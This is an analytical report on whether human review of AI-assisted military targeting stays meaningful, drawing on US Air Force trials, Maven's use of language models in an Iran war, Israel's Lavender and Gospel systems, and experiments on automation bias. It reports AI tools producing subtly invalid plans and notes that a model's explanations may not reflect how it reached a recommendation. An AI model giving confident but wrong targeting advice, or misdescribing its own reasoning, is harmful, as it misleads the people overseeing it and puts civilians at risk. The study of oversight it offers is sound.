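Some of the speed-up in the first trial may have come from practice, because the staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

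The second trial shows most clearly why plans are hard to check. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team running the trials, said that not all of the machine's plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target in cloudy weather. The aircraft, weapon and target may all look sensible, and a reviewer will find the fault only by comparing the sensor with the forecast. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) says such subtle errors take more expertise to correct.

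Checking could easily use up the time the tool saves. If a battle manager spent two minutes on each of the machine's ten options, the review would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people took to produce three options. Some tools generated far more than ten. In the official account *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Nobody could read them all, so the tools ranked them, and a battle manager who carefully checks the top three still relies on the software to have chosen the right three.

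DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that operators chose from the ranked options in these lists and told developers, who often sat beside them, what was wrong. The tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. They also suggested ships, space systems and Army missile batteries that Air Force staff would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger valued these suggestions but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Operators may therefore be least able to check the suggestions that add most to what they already know.

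The large gap in the third trial, 97 against 48 per cent, came under conditions that favoured the machines. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure, with about 20 pages of new material to remember. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

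The simulation did not fully include weather, which was the source of the general's example of a bad plan. Henley (2026) explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that staff introduced weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed errors like the one involving the infrared weapon.

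Only 48 per cent of the hurried human planners' plans were valid, so they may also miss many faults in a machine's plan, which would lower *d* in the checking rule. Spotting a fault is often easier than avoiding one, so *d* could still be fairly high, but the published results don't include *d*. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initially sceptical participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point, which she said increased her trust. Someone who expects to finish a draft has a reason to read it closely, but may lose the habit once the drafts seem complete.

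In MASH, one tool recommended what to do about a target, another matched weapons to that action, and a third built the plan around them. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 per cent of the time. A reviewer who sees only the finished plan may be unable to tell where an error entered. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that operators served as expert evaluators, looking for flaws in the tools' reasoning, which probably made them more alert than ordinary users would be. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. That leaves roughly ten minutes for each, but it is unclear how much of that the team spent checking.

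DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that data analysis was still under way after the event. The July 2026 trial moved further from problems with checkable answers. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

The published accounts of the trials give good evidence that machines can produce plans quickly. They don't report how often operators accepted a bad plan or rejected a good one, so they can't show whether the operators relied on the tools too much or too little.

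### Language models in Maven

The output of Maven's language models also takes effort to check. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Bateman and Manson had reported that the language models do not find targets in images. Both descriptions can be right if other models detect objects and the language model turns those detections and other reports into a ranked list.

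A reviewer can check a box drawn on an image by looking at the image. A ranking can't be checked as directly, because it depends on what the model read and how it weighed the items. Omissions are especially hard to detect. If a model summarises 40 reports on a building and leaves out the one that mentions a clinic, the summary still reads well, and the reviewer can discover the omission only by reading the reports. Links to the sources make it easier to check what the summary includes but do little to reveal what it leaves out.

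Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates will make operators too deferential. They also warn that operators learn to distrust and bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped. Either could happen, depending on whether operators can notice the errors. To show how unreliable such models can be, they cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. That range is a poor guide to Maven because the benchmark dates from 2025 and answering quiz questions is a different task from summarising reports that the software supplies.

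The models behind Maven can also change quickly. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight in May 2026. Its January strategy calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of release. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but reviewers who have learned where one model tends to err may look in the wrong places when another replaces it.

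### Whether explanations help

Many developers try to solve these difficulties by having the aid explain itself. The 2003 experiments with camouflaged soldiers showed that a general explanation of why an aid might err could increase people's reliance on it, even when the aid was bad. An explanation of a particular recommendation might be more useful, since it could point to the evidence behind it. In the second DASH trial, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident. The published accounts don't show whether they were more confident in good recommendations than in bad ones.

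Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Very technical explanations can do this, and so can simple ones, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. A short reason is easy to accept and can make a recommendation seem better supported without giving the reader anything to check.

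By the checking rule, an explanation improves review if it makes a check easier or more likely to catch an error. For the infrared weapon, the explanation "closest available aircraft with a suitable weapon" is simple and may even be true, but it leaves out the information needed to spot the fault. "Infrared sensor; forecast over target: thick cloud" is just as short, and anyone who knows how the sensor works can see the problem from it. A language model's explanation of its own recommendation needs extra caution, because the model generates that text too, and it may not describe how the model reached the recommendation.

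MeriTalk reports that Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, wanted the service to build trust in AI through leadership, culture and risk management rather than through technical transparency alone. That may be realistic for models that nobody can fully explain, but leadership and culture can also encourage people to trust a bad tool.

Developers can test an explanation by measuring how often reviewers approve right and wrong recommendations, with and without it. If the explanation raises both rates, it is only making the aid more persuasive.

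## Whether volume and time pressure turn approval into a formality

Even an easy check takes time, and an aid that proposes targets faster than people can examine them leaves less time for each one. The average comes from a simple division:

review time per target = total reviewer time ÷ number of recommendations

In 2024 an American officer told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At 80 an hour, his average time per target fell from two minutes to 45 seconds.

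He may still have looked at the evidence for just as long. Suppose he used to spend 90 of his 120 seconds switching between programs and 30 looking at the target. If Maven cut the switching to 10 seconds, he would have 35 seconds left to look. Drew Cukor estimates that staff once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, so much larger savings may be possible. In a 100-minute job, cutting the gathering from 97 minutes to 3 would make the whole job almost 17 times as fast without shortening the analysis. CSIS argues on similar grounds that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but gives no error rates to show whether it has.

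An average can also hide a sensible division of effort. An officer who approves 80 targets in an hour could spend 20 seconds on each of 70 obvious ones and 3 minutes 40 seconds on each of the other 10. That works only if the officer can tell which are difficult, and a wrong target may look obvious.

Extra recommendations put reviewers under time pressure only if someone insists that approvals keep up. A commander can instead add reviewers, let the queue grow, or raise the confidence score a target needs to enter it. Review time therefore depends on command decisions as well as the software.

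### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed allegations of rubber-stamping come from Israel's war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets for assassination. They described Lavender, a machine-learning program that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The program was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

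By this account, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp".

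If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. The officers' check that the target was male would miss most of the errors they knew about. It could catch a militant's wife who now had his phone, but not his brother or a man with the same name.

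The army could also change how many names appeared. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted for more. B. also said that at some settings the program began to list civil defence workers and police officers.

Lowering the threshold adds names that are more likely to be wrong and leaves reviewers less time to check each one. Suppose that 10,000 people score above 90, of whom 5 per cent are not militants, and another 10,000 score between 80 and 90, of whom 30 per cent are not. Moving the threshold from 90 to 80 would double the list and raise the number of wrong names from 500 to 3,500. The same reviewers would have half as long for each name. Even if they still caught the same share of errors, seven times as many would get through. An error rate estimated from a sample of the shorter list would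 also be too low for the longer one.

The Israeli military denied having such a kill list and described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the military's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. The military could have such a rule while some units ignored it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on an international law blog, finds the two accounts partly compatible. In both, software processes the data first, but they differ over whether anyone then analysed and vetted the result before a strike team received it.

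A later Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people and described much more variation. It covered both Lavender and the Gospel, a system that searches satellite images, intercepted communications and other data for targets such as tunnels and rockets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine generated 100 a day. To keep up, the office would have to finish one target every 14 minutes, day and night, instead of about one a week.

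The army responded by adding people and requiring less corroboration. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in what the Post's sources called the target factory, where vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. Two people familiar with the work said that at the start of the war the army reduced the number of pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

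The military told the Post that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation, and that the tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. These accounts may conflict partly because practices differed between units. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures are believed to have varied across sectors and commanders, so one officer could have spent 20 seconds on a name while another spent hours.

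Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post, judge that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The Post's reporting only partly supports the first claim, because it describes both long reviews and checks that confirmed only that the target was male. The best direct evidence for the second claim is B.'s account of the moving threshold. Commanders' choices seem to explain more than operators' credulity does, but they also help explain the 20-second approvals, so they are no reason to doubt that those happened.

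### Deference and orders to defer

An operator defers when they approve a recommendation despite having the time, evidence and authority to question it. An organisation orders deference when it withholds one of these, for example by telling officers to act on a list without opening the files behind it. The approval logs could look the same in both cases. Kahn and colleagues, following the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo, similarly treat over-reliance as human error unless an organisation's procedures require operators to carry out recommendations without critical thinking.

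By Abraham's account, approval became a formality mostly because the Israeli army ordered it. His sources said they were to treat it essentially as an order when Lavender classified someone as a militant. One defended the policy by saying that junior militants were not worth an intelligence officer's time. An officer who followed the policy was obeying superiors who had seen the error rate and accepted it, which is different from failing to notice that the machine could be wrong.

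Some operators also seem to have trusted Lavender. B. preferred a statistical mechanism to the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grief and anger can distort decisions about whom to kill. But B. was comparing Lavender with only one kind of human judgement, and the officers could have combined its score with a careful review by someone less affected.

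Several officers said that careful review was impossible at this volume. One told Middle East Eye, according to The Conversation, that having a person check every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Roughly estimated, the 300 soldiers reported by the Post could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about five days, working 12 hours a day. Thirty soldiers would have needed about seven weeks. The real figure could be much higher, because these soldiers had other work and the list kept changing. Still, it seems the army could have given many of the names a half-hour check if it had accepted a slower campaign.

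The same figures show how the army weighed time against mistakes. Suppose a half-hour check catches 80 per cent of errors. If one name in ten is wrong, an analyst would find one wrong name for every 12.5 checks, or about six hours of work. An army that skips the check is treating six hours of an analyst's time as worth more than avoiding one wrong strike, unless it believes the check would catch far fewer errors. Training operators to be more sceptical would not change that choice.

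Pressure for results can lead people to either accept or override a decision aid, depending on which keeps the operation moving. F-35 squadrons that needed aircraft in the air overrode ALIS when its alerts would have stopped them flying. Officers in Gaza under pressure to produce targets accepted Lavender's output, which let them continue. Soldiers with a heavy workload may therefore be quick to approve a machine's proposal to strike and to dismiss its warning that civilians are nearby. Measuring their response to only one kind of output would give a misleading picture of how much they trusted the software.

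Whether a reviewer can get more time also depends on where the deadline comes from. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute because they believed a missile was heading towards them. An officer reviewing a suspected militant's home as a potential target usually faces a deadline that another officer set and can extend.

### Maven in the war with Iran

American officials have published strike totals for the 2026 war with Iran, but not review times. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at the conference Harper covered that Maven helped strike 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

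Those totals are compatible with almost any amount of review. A single desk approving every target around the clock would have had about four minutes for each. A team of 100 reviewers, each working 12 hours a day, would have had three and a half hours per target overall, and a little over an hour per target on the first day.

Analysts may also have examined many of these targets long before the war. Armed forces keep files on an adversary's bases and missile sites for years, so a commander can approve such a target quickly without skipping any work. Kane and Chaudhry describe Claude's part in the first 1,000 targets but do not make clear how many were new and how many the software only ranked.

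A high rate of strikes does not require AI. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than twice that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so planners in 2003 managed a sizeable fraction of it with older tools. But they had far more people. Their cell for urgent targets had more than 2,000, and the 18th Airborne Corps later matched it with about 20.

Using software both to cut staff and to find more targets can sharply reduce the time available to review each one. GZERO Media reports that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from around 1,000 to 5,000 a day. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had to examine all 5,000, they would have just under three minutes for each. Giving each target half an hour would take more than 200 people. "Processing" a target may involve much less than approving a strike on it, so these figures describe a possible burden,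 not what happened in Iran.

Kraus also relates an account of an officer clicking "Accept. Accept. Accept.", and it is ambiguous in the same way. According to CSIS, part of an analyst's work in Maven is validating the labels that AI puts on objects in images. One second may be enough to confirm the label "truck" when the image clearly shows a truck, but it is far too little to decide whether the truck is a lawful target. The anecdote doesn't include a count of wrong labels, so we can't tell from it whether the officer was checking.

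The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Katrina Manson, the reporter who collected the story, told GZERO Media that the process behind that decision moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Kraus quotes General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to support Ukraine, as saying that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". If commanders think of human approval as temporary, they have less reason to pay for the staff needed to make it meaningful.

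### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

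The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. The results of the main inquiry were still unpublished in late October.

Its publicly known findings come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises their account. The officials named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. The headline goes further than the evidence, because AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon has not published a conclusion.

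Inquiries have therefore not publicly settled AI's part in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may be right, but that would not show how closely the person examined the evidence, because someone can approve a target that a machine recommended and nobody checked.

If the officials' account is accurate, staffing cuts and outdated images would have affected review in different ways. Staffing cuts reduce the hours available for review, which more people or a slower pace could restore. But if the only image on file predates a building's use as a school, a reviewer could study it for an hour and still approve the strike. Extra time would help only if the reviewer used it to request a new image or consult another source.

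### Somalia before and after Maven

Few people have tried to measure whether Maven changed the harm to civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, made an attempt for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and The Intercept. He compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's software arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the counts:

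| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which is 35 more than before. The actual increase was 54. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average toll per strike, which could come from worse targeting, riskier targets or a few very deadly strikes.

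Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any software.

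The date Maven arrived also doesn't reliably show when anyone relied on it. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the first version, so at least some of them were not using it for part of the "after" period. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes involved AI. Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm there, but these counts could not show that it increased harm either. Showing that would require comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and against similar targets.

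Maven's role is clearer in one strike that Shabibi describes. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

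The system correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to judge, during a raid, whether the people in it were a threat. Even a detector that never mistook an object could lead to wrong strikes if it drew attention to more people than anyone had time to identify.

### The legal scholars' argument

Many legal scholars expect human approval of AI targeting to become a formality. Kahn and colleagues cite several who warn that operators could go from actively making decisions to passively receiving the software's output. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

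Volume and time pressure can turn approval into a formality even when officers are neither lazy nor gullible. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm of an attack against its military advantage. Both judgments require facts about a particular place and time. Armed forces buy targeting software largely for speed, and if they hired reviewers in proportion to its output, they would lose much of the speed and labour savings. Reviewers will therefore have less time for each target. They will also see mostly correct recommendations, rarely learn about the wrong ones, and hear complaints when the queue grows. Their signature remains useful to the organisation even after they stop checking, because it shows that a human approved the strike.

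This account of the incentives is plausible, and Abraham's sources describe something very close to it, but it is weak in assuming that the checking happens at the last approval. The Post reported that, before the war, a target needed at least two independent sources and validation by a senior officer and a military lawyer to enter Israel's target bank. A commander who receives a file after those checks might reasonably approve it in 20 seconds.

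Earlier stages of review provide more protection when their checks are independent. Suppose an aid recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and two analysts review them in turn. If each analyst independently catches 80 per cent of the errors they receive, 4 wrong targets would reach the commander. If both relied on the same outdated photograph, the second would catch nothing that the first had missed, and 20 would get through. If each assumed that the other had checked, all 100 would reach the commander, who would see the same kind of file in all three cases.

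A commander could find out which case applied by asking what each analyst had done, but the Post's sources suggest that Israeli commanders often could not tell. Reports to senior leaders did not identify which conclusions came from an algorithm and which came from human sources. One former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew. The argument that review happens at earlier stages is a good reason not to infer rubber-stamping from a single approval time, but it is weak support for the Israeli system, where the reported cuts were to those stages.

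Shereshevsky (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, raises a different objection in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. He criticises his colleagues for often assuming without evidence that people will defer to AI, and for overlooking algorithm aversion, which research suggests is common when the stakes are high. An experiment he ran with two colleagues found no automation bias. The objection is fair about individual psychology, but it has less force when an organisation orders deference, because an officer who distrusts the machine may still follow the order.

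Shereshevsky is more worried about volume itself, even if people check every target properly. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have often left such targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all. He and Yuval Shany argue that software removes much of that practical limit if it finds 50 targets a day, where people might have found 100 in a year. An army could then cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. One remedy they consider is to restrict strikes that software helped to plan. When civilians are at risk, such strikes would be allowed only against high-value targets, or would be presumed illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm.

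He presents this as theory and admits that a determined army might cause as much destruction without such software. The theory is hard to test because looser rules can also increase strikes, as the Somali figures illustrate. But if he is right, better review would solve only part of the problem, because halving the share of strikes that hit the wrong target would not reduce the number of wrong strikes if the total doubled.

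### What a short approval time proves

The time a person spends on an approval limits what they can have done. A reported time is more informative when the account also describes the task, as the reports from Gaza and the United States show.

| Account | Task | Time per target | What the person cannot have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| American officer using Maven | Approving targets | 45 seconds on average, at the top rate | Traced several reports to their sources for most targets |
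| Abraham's source | Confirming that the target was male | About 20 seconds | Read the raw intelligence |
| NZ Herald, quickest cases | Vetting a Gospel or Lavender recommendation | 3 minutes | Watched the site for signs of civilians |
| NZ Herald, slowest cases | Vetting a Gospel or Lavender recommendation | 5 hours | Followed the target's movements over several days |

The 20-second account is strong evidence of weak review mainly because Abraham's sources also said that the army had dropped the requirement to examine the underlying intelligence. Without that detail, the 20 seconds could have been the final approval after a week of work. A short approval time does not prove that the target was wrong, that nobody else had checked it, or that the approver trusted the machine. An officer may privately doubt a recommendation and approve it because of an order.

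Long approval times are no more conclusive than short ones. A reviewer may leave a file open while answering the phone, or spend an hour reading summaries that all repeat the same error. Requiring every approval to take at least five minutes would make quick approvals longer, but some reviewers would just wait until the time was up.

A better test would follow the same reviewers on quiet and busy days, plant errors in their queue and record which evidence they opened. If they caught 80 per cent of the errors on quiet days but only 20 per cent on busy ones, volume would be weakening the review. If the rate stayed at 80 per cent, the faster approvals would probably reflect time the software had saved. No such figures are publicly available from Gaza or the war with Iran.

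## What experiments and surveys of military personnel found

Without error counts from the field, the best direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control an aid's recommendations and record how people respond. The results seem to conflict. Israeli personnel were warier of an AI aid than of human analysts, American cadets seldom switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice, and AI labels had no detectable effect on Australian cadets. But in a simulated drone mission at a university laboratory, participants reversed most of the decisions that a robot randomly disagreed with. Much of the conflict arises because the studies differed in what participants could see for themselves and in what counted as rejecting advice.

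### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

The largest of these studies is *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026. Shereshevsky, the legal scholar who criticised his colleagues for assuming that people defer to AI, ran it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of an AI targeting aid in military use and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, using information from either the aid or human intelligence officers.

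The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes two competing expectations. Decision-makers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because they worry about AI's limitations and who would be accountable for its mistakes.

The results supported the second expectation. According to Shereshevsky's summary, participants were more willing to approve a strike on the word of human officers, especially when it would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. He adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

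Officers can prefer human analysts and still approve a very high share of the machine's recommendations. If they approved 95 per cent of strikes recommended by an analyst and 90 per cent of those recommended by the aid, the experiment would still show algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky's summary and the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), report which source participants preferred, but neither gives the size of the gap or the approval rates, so it is unclear whether participants were hard to persuade.

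The comparison can also detect only one kind of over-reliance, which is deferring to a machine more than to a human. It would miss people who approve whatever they receive from either source, because approval rates would be equally high for both sources. To detect those people, the researchers would have needed to plant errors.

It is also unclear whether the preference was a mistake. A rational decision maker would approve fewer strikes recommended by a less reliable source, and Israeli personnel may well have known of the reports about Lavender's errors.

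The finding about information is more useful to designers. The scenarios in the second experiment included three points of source data, according to a reader's summary of the paper in a comment on Schneier on Security. The gap in approval rates between the aid's strikes and the analysts' could have closed because participants approved more of the aid's, fewer of the analysts', or both. The abstract says that explanatory features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. The extra data would be a real improvement if it helped participants recognise bad strikes, but equal approval rates don't show that it did.

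The same reader noted that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary were more likely to approve strikes. These traits could matter more than the source of the information. An officer who wants revenge may approve a machine's recommendation without particularly trusting machines.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues deliberately included wrong recommendations in their survey. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The cadets learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly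 from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reported an earlier run of the same exercise with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The 702 adults who were 25 or younger and had attended university were the comparison group for the cadets.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 cases (3.9 per cent) and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These figures understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3) do not overlap,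 so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper's second main result is less secure. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. But judging by the number of trials, many of these "rejections" seem to have been cases in which the participant already agreed with the AI.

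Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis includes nearly all of these, 516. The AI was right at random half the time, so in a choice between two answers, its advice should have differed from the cadet's first answer in only about 262 rounds. The rest of the 516 must be rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

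The paper counted participants as following the advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. This reading is inferred from the counts. The supplement does not separate the rounds by the participant's first answer, which would confirm it or rule it out.

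Practice scores give a rough idea of how much difference this makes. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 per cent.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds expected from the design | 524 | 1,560 |
| Rounds in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds with correct advice, if half were correct | 258 | 796 |
| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
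| Of these, first answer already right, if accuracy matched practice | 199 | 414 |
| Possible real rejections, out of all wrong first answers | 30 of 59 | 304 of 382 |

On these assumptions, cadets whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice about half the time, and civilians about 80 per cent of the time. However, accuracy may have changed after practice. If both groups were right in 65 per cent of the easier rounds, the rates would be 68 per cent for cadets and 72 per cent for civilians. The cadets may therefore have been more willing than civilians to accept good advice, as the researchers had predicted, although they later concluded that the evidence was against this. Under either set of assumptions, both groups often kept a wrong answer when the AI offered the right one.

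Keeping their initial answer did them little harm on average, because the advice was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss between the two answers. Participants did not know this. The researchers told them either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that it was still being tested and trained. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard the first description, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Their response to the description was reasonable given what they knew, but the description had no connection with how often the advice was right. The experiment therefore measured how cadets respond to a claim about reliability and did not test whether they can judge reliability from experience.

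### Training, knowledge and skill

Defense One (2026) presented the West Point study as good news that cadets can learn to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. The study compared two existing groups and did not train some cadets to test them against the rest. Kahn and colleagues think military education is a likely cause of the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

The groups differed in other ways. A practice score of 52 per cent in a two-way choice is close to chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, when fewer people had used language models. The cadets were future officers identifying military aircraft, so they may have tried harder.

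Neither practice scores nor knowledge and experience of AI significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for both. This is some evidence against the idea that skill, or teaching cadets about AI, explains the gap. General military training, motivation, or the kind of person who enters West Point could still explain it.

The cadets were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, but they were more sceptical of its accuracy. Among civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by about 7 points. An officer who is enthusiastic about AI may therefore still be quite willing to overrule the software.

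The larger survey is the main evidence that a little knowledge can increase reliance. Horowitz and Kahn scored people on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle range and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers interpret this as aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgment among those who know more.

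Better evidence than the switching rate alone comes from participants who had done badly in practice. As their background in AI increased, the accuracy of their switching rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. But only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the estimate for experts is less certain than the rest of the curve.

Participants in this survey changed their answers about 23 per cent of the time across human and AI advisers. That rate understates how easily they were persuaded, because the advice contradicted their first answer only about half the time. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the adviser supported, participants changed their answers in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

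### Whether participants could see the evidence

Participants deferred even more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first of its two experiments, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images of possible destinations, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified the missing symbol from memory, heard a humanoid robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

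The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and their decision about killing in 61.9 per cent. Their first answers had been right 72.1 per cent of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. They were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. If they had reversed both at the same rate, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent.

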